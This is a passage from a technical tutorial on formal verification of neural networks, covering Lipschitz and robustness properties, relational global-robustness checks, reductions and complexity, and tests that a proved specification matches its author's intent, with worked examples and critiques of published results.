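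Another way to avoid the scale of the scores is to compare classes. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) generalises the Lipschitz property to limit differences between chosen properties of the outputs in terms of differences between chosen properties of the inputs. The paper's example is a malware detector that counts suspicious patterns in a file and reports only the range the count falls in, such as 0–9 or 10–19. Reordering the file's bytes should not change the report, and small edits should change it only slightly.

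If the chosen output property is the class, a constant of zero means that no change in the input ever changes the class. Campion and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to robustness at every radius, which is in general strictly stronger than robustness at one radius. N satisfies this condition. Anderson and colleagues' small network is robust on [−1, 1] but fails the condition because its class changes at x = 4/3. Every classifier that outputs more than one class fails it, so even this generalisation can't usefully replace robustness at a stated radius.

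### Why the set of outputs hides steepness

The functions x and min(10x, 1) have the same set of outputs on [0, 1], namely every value from 0 to 1. The first rises steadily, while the second reaches 1 at x = 0.1 and stays there. A small ReLU network can compute the second as 1 − ReLU(1 − 10x). Any requirement on the set of outputs holds for both functions or for neither, because it doesn't depend on which input produced which output.

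The reachable set gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If two reachable outputs are a distance D apart and no two inputs are further apart than W, the constant is at least D/W. For N's margin on [−1, 1], which ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, the bound is 2/2 = 1, half the true constant. For min(10x, 1), the method gives a bound of 1, while the true constant is 10.

Dividing the region improves the bound. On the piece [0, 0.1], min(10x, 1) still ranges from 0 to 1, so the constant must be at least 10. However finely we divide the region, the result is only a lower bound, and a specification that limits steepness needs an upper bound. If we use an enclosure instead of the exact reachable set, we lose even the lower bound. A constant function has Lipschitz constant 0, but treating an enclosure of [0, 1] as its exact reachable set would give a lower bound of 1.

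### A better score for the same decisions

Local robustness implies nothing about the given scores, but it guarantees that good scores exist. For a two-class classifier, one such score is the signed distance to the boundary, which is the distance from x to the nearest input of the other class, positive for one class and negative for the other. Its sign matches the classifier's decision, provided that a score of zero goes to the class that contains the boundary, and its absolute value is exactly the radius within which the decision stays the same.

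Anderson and colleagues' network chooses class 1 below x = 4/3 and class 0 from there on. Class 1's lead is 1 − 3·ReLU(x − 1), which has a constant of 3. At x = 0 the lead is 1, so the certified radius is 1/3. The signed distance for the same decisions is 4/3 − x, which has constant 1 and gives the true radius, 4/3. (N has no boundary, so its distance would be infinite everywhere.)

The signed distance has L2 constant 1 on any convex set of inputs, such as the set [0, 1]ⁿ of valid images. In a convex set, the straight line between two inputs of different classes crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of the line. von Berg and colleagues state the result for every path-connected set, but it fails on a U-shaped set with long parallel arms 1 apart and one class in each arm. The signed distances at the two tips are 1 and −1, so the score changes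 by 2 over a distance of 1.

Béthune and colleagues prove that among the most accurate classifiers with Lipschitz constant 1, the signed distance to the ideal boundary gives the largest certificates. It also makes attacks easy to compute, since a single step along the gradient, with length equal to the size of the score, reaches the boundary. However, this function is hard to find because the ideal boundary is unknown. Even for a given network, computing the signed distance at x requires finding the nearest input with a different class, which is the robustness problem itself.

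*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if local Lipschitz constants certify a network's decisions at finitely many data points for a radius ε, then another function makes the same decisions at those points and has a single global Lipschitz constant that certifies them all. The proof uses the fact that two robust points with different classes must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both classes. The new function measures the distance to a boundary drawn midway between points of different classes.

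For Anderson and colleagues' network, take the points 0 and 2 and ε = 0.5. At 0 the lead is 1 and doesn't change within distance 0.5. At 2 the lead is −2 and changes at a rate of 3, so it can't reach zero within that distance. The local constants certify both points, but the global constant of 3 fails at 0 because 1 is less than 0.5 × 3. The function 1 − x has constant 1 and certifies both points, but it gives a different class from the original network for every input between 1 and 4/3. Leino and colleagues guarantee agreement only at the listed points, and they acknowledge that training may not find such a function. The theorem is a good reason to design a network around a global constant, but it doesn't certify anything about an already trained network.

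### What happened when a team checked all these properties

Casadio and colleagues tested how the properties relate. They used small networks with 30 hidden units and two datasets, Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and German traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained one network normally and the others with an added penalty for violating one of three properties. They then used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images per dataset, with an L∞ radius of 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. The Lipschitz property was the anchored one. Each cell shows the percentage of images for which the property held, first for clothing and then for traffic signs.

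| Property checked | Ordinary training | Strong classification training | Standard training | Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classification robustness | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| standard robustness | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100 / 97.0 |
| Lipschitz property | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

(No whole number of images out of 200 gives 65.8%, but 131 out of 199 does, so at least one image is probably missing.)

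Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps in proving a weaker one. Networks trained for the Lipschitz property never satisfied it but almost always satisfied standard robustness. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two properties had unequal limits. A Lipschitz constant of 10 over a radius of 0.1 implies standard robustness with δ = 1, but the test allowed δ = 10. Lipschitz training therefore used a limit ten times as strict as standard training did. A fair comparison would have included standard training with δ = 1.

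The limit of 10 was also strict for the L∞ norm. Under this norm, even a score that gives each of 784 pixels a weight of 0.02 has a Lipschitz constant of about 15.7.

The first two rows illustrate the 2δ rule. With standard training, about two thirds of the clothing images satisfied standard robustness, but only 2% kept the correct class. A change of 10 is guaranteed to preserve the class only if the margin exceeds 20. The Lipschitz-trained network satisfied standard robustness on all the clothing images, so if Marabou settled every case, the network correctly classified at most 34% of them with a margin above 20. Because δ was chosen without looking at the margins, standard robustness was easy to prove but gave little information about whether the network's decisions would change.

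A fixed ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, at most the product of its layers' norms, and it satisfies the Lipschitz property for every L at or above that constant. Casadio and colleagues write that some networks satisfy standard robustness but fail the Lipschitz property for every L, because one can always make the distance between the two inputs small enough to violate the inequality. This is false for a fixed ReLU network, because the output change shrinks along with the input distance.

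For every L, there is a network that satisfies standard robustness but fails the Lipschitz property for that L. One example is a network that computes min(kx, 1) on [0, 1], with x̂ = 0 and k > L. Its output changes by at most 1, but its anchored constant is k. No single ReLU network fails the property for every L, because its function would have to be infinitely steep somewhere, as √x is at 0.

### A weaker property in place of a Lipschitz one

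Engineers sometimes prove a weaker property because their tools can't express the one they want. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied a small drone modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. A network takes six quantities describing the drone's motion and position as input, and steers the drone by shifting its centre of mass. The researchers wanted the output to change in proportion to the input around each training point, and trained one network with a penalty on steep changes.

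Marabou couldn't handle a formula that contained the distance between the inputs, so the bound that depended on this distance was replaced with a fixed limit, δ, on the change in output. The natural choice is δ = L·ε, the largest change that the Lipschitz property allows in a ball of radius ε. A counterexample to this weaker property also violates the Lipschitz property, but proving the weaker property doesn't prove the Lipschitz property, because the output might still change by δ over a distance much smaller than ε.

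The paper's formula and the code both use L/ε instead of L·ε. For radii below 1, this makes the limit too lenient by a factor of 1/ε². With L = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the limit should be 0.0001, but the code allows a change of 1, which even a network with a Lipschitz constant of 100 would satisfy. The error also means that a smaller ball permits a larger change instead of a smaller one.

The effect is visible when the results for the specially trained network are arranged by the limit the code applied. A dash marks combinations the study didn't include.

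| Allowed change, L/ε | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0% |
| 0.01 | – | 23.9% | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In ten of the sixteen combinations of L and ε, the allowed change was 1 or more, and all ten had a success rate of 100%. The study's other properties treat outputs between 0.184 and 0.19 as intermediate steering commands, so a change of 1 in those units would be enormous. If the output was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 1 would cover its entire range. These ten results therefore provide almost no information about the controller. The other six are informative, but they measure standard robustness with the limit in the left-hand column.

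The printed code has two further weaknesses. It subtracts the network's output from the reference output without taking the absolute value, so it would miss a sudden rise in the output. It also takes the reference output from a stored list of training outputs. If that list holds the commands the network learned to imitate, the check measures training error as well as robustness. This might explain why shrinking the radius from 0.001 to 0.0001 left the success rate at 99.7%.

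For the ordinarily trained network, the same step lowered the rate from 98.5% to 96.1%. That can't happen if both checks cover the same points, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Some queries timed out, so the two checks may cover different points.

Kessler and colleagues are right that any counterexample they found also violates the Lipschitz property for the stated L, because for radii below 1 the coded limit is higher than the intended one. The mistake therefore affects only the cases where verification succeeded.

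Proving standard robustness at several radii comes closer to proving the Lipschitz property than proving it at one radius. Suppose a verifier proves it at radii ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on, with δ set to L times the radius each time. An input at a distance between ε/2 and ε from x̂ then changes the output by at most L·ε, which is at most 2L times its distance. The same holds between each pair of neighbouring radii, so the checks prove an anchored Lipschitz bound of 2L for all distances from half the smallest radius up to ε. The function min(10x, 1) passes at radius 1 with L = 1, but fails at radius 0.5, where its output reaches 1 and the limit is 0.5.

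### Which property to require

The specification should contain the property that the rest of the system depends on.

| How the system uses the output | Property to require | What the author must also state |
|---|---|---|
| acts on the winning class | local robustness | the class, and a small positive margin to avoid ties |
| needs a command to stay within limits, or an advisory never to appear | containment of the reachable set | the allowed set, in physical units |
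| passes a range of values to another calculation, such as a flight simulation | interval property | the largest acceptable width |
| acts on the size of a score or measurement near known inputs | standard robustness | δ, and whether it applies to scores or probabilities |
| must respond gradually throughout its operating range | Lipschitz property over all pairs of inputs | both norms, the region and the units of L |

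A property can be proved by proving any other property that implies it. For a classifier, a sensible order is to try the margin with a known Lipschitz constant first, since this takes a single run of the network, then interval bounds on the margin, and then a complete verifier on the images that remain. Failing one of the first two tests does not rule out robustness. For example, N fails the Lipschitz test at radius 1 but is robust at every radius.

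Checking a weaker property than the one required can reveal violations, but passing the check doesn't prove the requirement. For example, if a tool can check only standard robustness and the system needs a Lipschitz limit, the engineer can use the tool to find violations but should record the Lipschitz requirement as unproved. A classifier's specification should pair any Lipschitz limit with a minimum margin, since otherwise anyone can meet the limit by dividing the scores by a large number.

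## Properties that compare two runs of the network

Local robustness, standard robustness and an anchored Lipschitz bound fix the reference input and let only the other input vary. A Lipschitz property over all pairs lets both inputs vary and constrains how one run of the network relates to another. Researchers call this a relational property, or a hyperproperty.

A single misclassified input can disprove local robustness, but disproving a Lipschitz limit takes two inputs, whose outputs may each be acceptable alone. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* that a Lipschitz limit is relational even when it covers only one small ball. They suggest that this is why most research prefers properties with one varying input, for which mature methods exist.

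Those properties cover only inputs inside the chosen balls. Global robustness is meant to cover a whole region by comparing every pair of inputs in it that are close together.

### Why the class can't stay the same everywhere

The obvious definition of robustness requires the network to give the same class to any two inputs in η within distance d of each other. Anderson and colleagues' small network fails this for every d above 0, because its class changes at x = 4/3 and inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together.

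Every classifier that gives more than one class on a convex region fails in the same way. A straight line between two inputs with different classes can be divided into steps of length d or less. At least one of these steps must change the class, because otherwise both ends would have the same class. Only a classifier that gives a single class throughout the region, as N does, can pass.

The argument fails if the region has gaps wider than d, for example between the values of a categorical input, or if a tie counts as both classes. Wurm gives an example of such a tie in which two scores are equal from −1/2 to 1/2, with a different class winning on each side. Wurm states that some class is among the winners throughout every ball of radius 1, but the ball around 0 contains clear wins for both classes. The correct radius is 1/2. Trained networks hardly ever have such wide ties, so a usable definition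 has to relax some requirement.

### Limiting the change in score

One repair is to drop the class and limit each score instead:

|f_l(x) − f_l(x′)| ≤ δ for any two inputs x and x′ in η within distance d.

Katz and colleagues defined global robustness this way in 2017. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for one chosen score. The formula suits controllers, such as adaptive cruise control, the paper's example, where similar traffic situations should lead to similar commands. Each of N's scores satisfies the formula with δ = d.

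If the limit on the output difference is proportional to the distance between the inputs, the property on a convex region is an ordinary Lipschitz bound, and the maximum input distance d no longer matters. The line between any two inputs can be divided into steps shorter than d, and if the limit holds for each step, it holds for the whole line.

For a classifier, this repair allows the class to change only where the margin is at most 2δ, as standard robustness does. The other repairs also treat inputs near the decision boundary differently, but they still define the property in terms of the class.

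### Letting the network abstain

Leino and colleagues add an extra output, ⊥, which marks inputs that the network does not classify. Their version of global robustness requires any two inputs within distance d of each other to get the same class, unless at least one gets ⊥.

Their network satisfies this by construction. Let j be the class with the highest score, and let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i. The score of ⊥ is

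y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·r.

If y_j is higher than this threshold, no rival can overtake class j within distance r, so the decision is locally robust at radius r. Otherwise the network abstains. The resulting network is globally robust at distance 2r, because two inputs that are locally robust at radius r and have different classes are more than 2r apart.

In Anderson and colleagues' network, the two scores have Lipschitz constants 4 and 2. For a global distance of 0.5, r is 0.25, so the winning class must lead by more than (4 + 2) × 0.25 = 1.5. Class 1 never leads by more than 1, so the network would abstain on every input of that class. Leino and colleagues give a tighter version that uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, which is 3 here. The required lead falls to 0.75, and the network abstains only on inputs between 1.08 and 1.58. This interval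 is 0.5 wide, the minimum needed to keep the classes 0.5 apart.

The table shows Leino and colleagues' results for L2 distances. The last column is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without abstaining.

| Dataset | Local radius r | Global distance 2r | Accuracy if it never abstains | Correct and not abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
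| MNIST | 1.58 | 3.16 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 72/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 72/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

A network that always abstains is also globally robust, so a specification must set a minimum for the last column. Because of how it was trained, the CIFAR-10 network has a Lipschitz bound of about 16. The bound for an ordinarily trained network is above 10 million, which would make that network abstain almost everywhere.

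A system that answers only when a sound local verifier has proved its decision robust at radius r is globally robust at 2r, without a relational proof. However, the verifier must run on every input, which can be slow. With a Lipschitz bound computed in advance, Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while an older method based on convex bounds took 42 minutes.

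### Requiring stability only at high confidence

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) weakens global robustness without changing the classifier. If the network's confidence at x (its largest softmax probability) is above a threshold t, every x′ within distance d of x must get the same class as x. The reasoning is that a good network should have low confidence near its decision boundary.

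This still forbids a confident prediction from having a neighbour that the network puts in a different class with low confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) calls that version asymmetric and proposes a symmetric one, which requires the same class only if the network is confident at both inputs. Suppose the network is 95% sure that a picture shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% sure that it shows a cat. With t = 80%, this pair violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. Allowing the pair is reasonable if the system rejects every prediction below 80%. In effect, the symmetric property is Leino and colleagues' definition with low confidence in place of ⊥.

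If the network classifies an image as a cat with 60% confidence, a person reviews it. The symmetric version allows a small change to the image to make the network classify it as a dog with 95% confidence, which the system accepts. The asymmetric version forbids this.

For Anderson and colleagues' network, when t = 70%, the asymmetric property holds for distances up to 0.28 and the symmetric property for distances up to 0.56. When t = 75%, the symmetric property holds at every distance, but only because the network's confidence in class 1 never exceeds 73%.

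A network with low confidence can pass a specification that has a confidence condition without being stable. Athavale and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 and answered that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. But on a bounded region, dividing all scores by a large enough number lowers every confidence below the threshold t without changing any decision. The specification should therefore state how often the network's confidence must exceed t on real data.

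With two classes, a threshold near 50% excludes almost no inputs, because the winner's probability is always above 50% except at a tie. Only a nearly constant classifier can then pass at a useful distance. Athavale and colleagues proved three of their four networks robust for thresholds above 50%. One of the three predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. It is right 77% of the time, but about 76% of the people in that dataset earn less, so always answering "no" would be right almost as often.

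Their fourth network, which rates credit risk, has counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 70%, and a binary search found 75% to be the lowest threshold at which the property holds. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) reports such a threshold as its main result, but measures confidence by scores instead of probabilities. With a three-hour limit, its verifier narrowed the threshold to a range 1.9 wide on average, compared with 154.7 for an earlier verifier.

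The same formula can express fairness if the two inputs describe people who differ in a sensitive attribute but are otherwise similar. Athavale and colleagues tested a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Changing only a defendant's ethnicity could change the prediction even when the network's confidence was 96.9%. They proved that this could not happen above 99.9% confidence, and the proof took almost three hours. The answer is unknown between these values because their verifier approximates the softmax function. The approximation error is zero for two classes, about 0.17 for three and about 0.5 for ten, so the method suits only networks with few classes.

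Mangal and colleagues instead require the Lipschitz limit to hold only with high probability for two random inputs, given that the inputs are close. The guarantee then depends on a statistical model of the inputs. For images, it also depends on very rare events, since even two MNIST images of the same digit are almost never close.

### Joining two copies of the network

To check a relational property with an ordinary verifier, we can place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one network with twice as many inputs and outputs. This is called self-composition. For N's first score, with d = δ = 0.1, the query asks for a violation, that is, for x and x′ such that

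−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x′ ≤ 1, −0.1 ≤ x − x′ ≤ 0.1 and y1 − y1′ > 0.1.

The case y1′ − y1 > 0.1 needs no separate query, because swapping the two inputs turns it into y1 − y1′ > 0.1. VNN-LIB 2.0 can directly express a query that compares two runs.

The joined network has twice as many ReLUs, which squares the number of possible on/off combinations, from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰ for an aircraft network. It also has ten inputs instead of five, so halving the range of every input produces 1,024 boxes instead of 32. The inputs range over a large region instead of a small ball, so more ReLUs can switch between on and off. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks. For properties about the class, the verifier must also rule out every ordered pair of different classes, or 20 pairs for five classes.

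Two mistakes are easy to make when writing the query. The first is defining x′ as x plus a change of up to d without clipping it to the input range. If x ranges from 0 to 1 and d is 0.1, x′ then ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, and the verifier may report an impossible input. The second is splitting the range at 0.5 and checking each half separately. This misses pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, so the verifier can "prove" a false property.

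### Keeping track of the difference

Bounding the two copies separately gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. On [−1, 1], N's first score lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in each copy, so this method shows only that the two scores differ by at most 1, however close the inputs are. If the inputs are within 0.01 of each other, the scores actually differ by at most 0.01.

Newer methods therefore bound the difference between the two copies layer by layer. ReLU never increases a difference, so h1 and h2 each differ by at most 0.01 between the copies, and y1 by at most 0.02. Treating x ≥ x′ and x < x′ separately removes the remaining factor of 2. When x ≥ x′, h1 can only be larger in the first copy and h2 only smaller, so the changes partly cancel and y1 differs by at most 0.01. The other case is the same with the signs reversed.

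Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, uses this kind of split. It chooses a hidden unit and handles two cases separately, according to which copy has the larger input to that unit. Ordinary branch and bound splits on whether a ReLU in one copy is active. For N, fixing the sign of x but not of x′ still leaves a bound of 0.02, because x′ may have the opposite sign.

The table gives the number of problems solved. SABRE first runs an existing approximate verifier, RaVeN, and splits only the problems that RaVeN does not solve. The last column gives the result for the better of two methods that split individual ReLUs after the same first step.

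| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting single ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 of 817 problems, or 39%. SABRE is incomplete because it never fixes the states of individual ReLUs, so more time would not settle every remaining case. On CIFAR-10, SABRE did worse than the older kind of split when the two inputs could differ by one grey level, but better when they could differ by three.

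For images, these "global" results cover no more of the input space than a local property does. The region η is a box around one test image with a radius of 2 to 12 grey levels. The property compares two inputs that both vary within this box and may differ from each other by 1 to 3 levels.

TwoSafe, a 2026 verifier by Athavale and colleagues, also uses zonotopes to track differences between the two runs, and it checks the confidence-based properties. The last two columns give the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version within two hours. Athavale and colleagues tested no thresholds below 0.6.

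| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | Distance d | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| law students' exam results | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| particle classification at CERN | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| human activity from sensors | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| human activity from sensors | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 2024 method had reportedly handled at most 15 ReLUs. The activity network's proof covers its entire normalised input space, so it is global. The ACAS Xu proof covers only the box from property 1, where the intruder is distant and much slower. A distance of 0.001 there corresponds to 60 feet or about a third of a degree.

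The asymmetric property implies the symmetric one at the same threshold, so once the asymmetric property is proved, there is no need to check the symmetric one. For the activity network at d = 0.001 and t = 0.6, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property in 1.4 seconds and then spent 11 seconds on the symmetric one. A counterexample to the symmetric property also disproves the asymmetric one. At d = 0.01 and t = 0.6, TwoSafe ran out of memory on the asymmetric property, but its counterexample to the symmetric one shows that both are false.

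### Reductions build a new network

Joining two copies of a network is a reduction, which replaces a question about one network with a question about another that has the same answer. An implication relates properties of a single network. N's local robustness does not imply any limit on its scores, but a verifier that handles only limits on scores can check N's local robustness if we give it a suitable new network.

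Wurm proves several reductions of this kind for L∞ distances.

| Question about f | Equivalent question | New network? |
|---|---|---|
| Is f locally robust, with class l? | Do f's outputs stay where class l wins? | no |
| Does f have standard robustness with limit δ? | Do two copies, one with its input fixed at x̂, differ by at most δ? | yes |
| Does f have standard robustness with limit δ? | Does a constant score δ always win against every difference f_i(x) − f_i(x̂) and its negative? | yes |
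| Is f locally robust, with class l? | Does the total amount by which other scores exceed class l's stay at 0? | yes |

In the second row, the extra copy is unnecessary if we can compute f(x̂) exactly, because we can then check the original network against the box f(x̂) ± δ.

For N with x̂ = 0 and δ = 1, the third row gives a network with the five scores |x|, x, −|x|, −x and 1. The last score is the highest, or tied for the highest, exactly when x is in [−1, 1], so this is the largest region on which N has standard robustness with δ = 1.

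The fourth row gives a network that computes ReLU(y2 − y1). This is 0 for every x because class 1 always has the higher score, so the new network has standard robustness with δ = 0. N does not have this property, since its scores change by up to 1 on [−1, 1]. Anyone who reads the reduction as an implication would wrongly conclude that N's scores are constant.

Wurm also reduces checking the global limit on score changes to checking whether two networks compute the same function. The reduction builds a network that takes x and a second set of inputs, which ReLUs convert into a change to x of at most d. This network runs f on x and on the changed input, and outputs any amount by which the score change exceeds δ. The limit holds if the network computes the same function as one that always outputs 0. As printed, Wurm's formula only produces changes of up to d/2, so it would miss violations at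 larger distances, but doubling one weight corrects this.

### What co-NP-completeness means in practice

From these reductions, Wurm concludes that the following problems are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under L∞:

- local robustness
- standard robustness
- an anchored Lipschitz bound
- containment of the outputs in a set defined by linear inequalities
- a global limit on score changes
- equivalence of two networks

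Wurm claims only that checking a Lipschitz limit over all pairs of inputs is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in co-NP. The problem is also in co-NP, and therefore co-NP-complete, because a violation has the same kind of short evidence as in a containment problem. The evidence specifies which ReLUs are active in each copy of the network and which score changes too much.

Wurm's hardness proof for the two Lipschitz problems contains an error that can be repaired. The proof turns a logical formula with n clauses into a network whose output is 0 at the centre of a cube. The output reaches n at a corner if the formula has a solution, and otherwise never exceeds n − 1. Wurm wrongly assumes that the output rises linearly from the centre, so that a Lipschitz limit of 2n − 1 separates the two cases. A clause with several true parts reaches its maximum before the corner, so the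 output can rise faster near the centre. For example, the formula made of all eight possible clauses on three variables has no solution, yet its network's output rises at a rate of 24 near the centre, above the limit of 15. Passing the output through one more unit, ReLU(output − (n − 1)), repairs the proof. The new output is 0 everywhere if there is no solution, and otherwise rises to 1 within a distance of 1/2.

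Under this classification, a fast method for any problem on the list would give a fast method for all of them, so rewriting a requirement as a different property does not avoid the worst case.

The classification ignores a doubling in size, so it does not distinguish local from global properties, but in practice the difference between them is very large. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), ordinary verification becomes difficult at a few million neurons, while SABRE's largest network has 9,518.

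TwoSafe can take longer to verify a smaller network than a larger one. At d = 0.001 and t = 0.7, it needed 1.4 seconds for the activity network, which has 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs, but almost two hours for the smaller ACAS Xu network. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier.

These problems are no easier under L2. Wurm reduces the L∞ versions of local and standard robustness to the L2 versions by adding layers that force every input into the smaller ball. But an L2 distance limit is not linear, so the argument for short evidence of a violation no longer works, and the L2 problems may be harder still.

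## Checking that a proved specification means what was intended

A successful proof doesn't show that the specification matches what its author intended, so the author has to test the specification separately from the network. The table lists five common mistakes in the order to check them. An empty region comes first because it makes every later answer from the verifier meaningless.

| | Mistake | Test | Sign of the mistake |
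|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty input region | delete the output condition and rerun | "unsatisfiable" |
| 2 | inverted requirement | run the query on a network that violates the property everywhere | "unsatisfiable" |
| 3 | preprocessing left out of the model | send the same raw inputs through the deployed system and the verified file | different scores |
| 4 | wrong norm or pixel scale | see whether a few hand-made inputs satisfy the input conditions | an intended input is outside, or an unintended one inside |
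| 5 | enclosure that excludes nothing | multiply the network's last layer by 10 and rerun | still proved |

### An empty region proves everything

If the input conditions contradict each other, no input satisfies the query, so the verifier answers "unsatisfiable" whatever the network does. For example, if someone swaps the input bounds for N and writes x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, a verifier will prove that class 1 always wins and also that class 2 always wins.

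Clipping can cause the same mistake. If a pixel has the value 120 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the radius is 8, the ball allows values from 112 to 128. A script that clips by keeping only values from 0 to 1 leaves none. Unusually fast proofs for every image are a warning sign. If the region consists of several boxes, each needs to be tested for emptiness separately, because one non-empty box makes the whole region satisfiable even if the others are empty.

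### A planted violation exposes an inverted query

To prove that class 1 wins on [−1, 1], the query for N must assert the violation, y1 ≤ y2, whereas an inverted query asserts y1 > y2. We can tell them apart by lowering the constant 0.5 in N's first score enough to make the property false everywhere on the region. With −0.5, class 1 still wins for x below −0.25, so both queries are satisfiable. With −3, class 2 wins everywhere on the region, so only the correct query is satisfiable.

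| Constant in y1 | Property | Correct query, y1 ≤ y2 | Inverted query, y1 > y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | true | unsatisfiable | satisfiable |
| −0.5 | false for some inputs | satisfiable | satisfiable |
| −3 | false for all inputs | satisfiable | unsatisfiable |

In the last row, the inverted query "proves" robustness for a network that gets every input wrong. A partial violation, as in the middle row, is a weaker test because both queries return "satisfiable". Running the network on the reported counterexample still distinguishes them. For the inverted query, the verifier might return x = −1, where the network predicts class 1, so the input doesn't violate the property.

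With more classes, the author should plant one violation per rival class by adding a large number to that rival's score. This also catches a query that joins the rivals with "and" instead of "or", because such a query isn't satisfied when only one rival wins. The robustness formula with swapped quantifiers also fails the test, since it holds for every network.

### Preprocessing, scale and norm

Suppose a program doubles a sensor reading before passing it to N. A proof that y1 ≤ 1.5 for x in [−1, 1] then covers only readings from −0.5 to 0.5. Given a raw reading of 1, the verified file outputs 1.5, but the deployed system outputs 2.5. Comparing the two on a few raw readings reveals that the verified file omits the doubling.

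Rescaling is multiplication and addition, so the author can add it to the verified network as an extra first layer. The author should then repeat the comparison on the new file. Roy and colleagues object to merging several networks into one file, a related practice, because the verified file is then not the one that runs.

Pixel scales differ even within one competition. Ladner and colleagues list radii of 1 to 15 for a traffic-sign benchmark and 1/255 for a benchmark of vision transformers. A radius of 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 and a radius of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 both mean one grey level. If someone uses a radius of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the region contains every possible image, which can be detected by testing whether it includes a completely different image. If someone uses 1/255 on the 0-to-255 scale, the region contains only the original image, which can be detected by testing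 whether it excludes an image with one pixel changed by one level.

One can check which norm a specification uses by changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by the radius r. The resulting image is in the L∞ ball of radius r but outside the L2 ball of the same radius, because its L2 distance from the original is 28r.

Converting the radius to physical units also helps. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns a robot's camera moving through a room, and the best verifiers proved 93 of its 100 properties. Ladner and colleagues give example movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than most people would expect from the phrase "robust to camera motion".

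### An enclosure that excludes nothing

A proof that a network's output probabilities lie between 0 and 1 is correct but useless. The last test in the table detects such loose bounds by multiplying the scores by ten. If the proof still holds, the bounds have room for outputs ten times as large as the network's own. For N, the bound y1 ≤ 1,000 still holds after multiplying the last layer by 600, but y1 ≤ 2 fails after multiplying it by 2.

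The rescaling test is suitable for limits on the size of outputs, including the δ in standard robustness. It isn't informative for properties of the winning class, because rescaling doesn't change which class wins. If the scores pass through a softmax, they should be rescaled before that step.

### Real-number proofs and floating-point programs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after almost every operation. As a real-number function, N scores class 1 higher than the other class by at least 0.5 at every input. A 32-bit version of N can lose this margin, because in the common 32-bit format neighbouring numbers just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) are 2 apart. At x = 16,777,216, the program rounds the class 1 score, x + 0.5, back to x, and the two scores tie.

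On [−1, 1] this is harmless, because rounding changes N's scores by at most about 0.00000006, far less than the margin. Bounding the accumulated rounding error takes more work for a large network.

VNN-LIB 2.0 requires the author of a query to declare its number type. An author who chooses `real`, as in the query for N, explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be wrong for the program. Writing `float32` in both declarations makes the query about 32-bit arithmetic instead. A query cannot mix the two types.

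This declaration removes an ambiguity, but the proved specification may still not mean what was intended. The exact meaning of `float32` depends on ONNX, which still lacks a formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to define one for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues' definition also assigns each network a single function, but some programs add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so the same input can produce different outputs.

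### Networks that change behaviour when deployed

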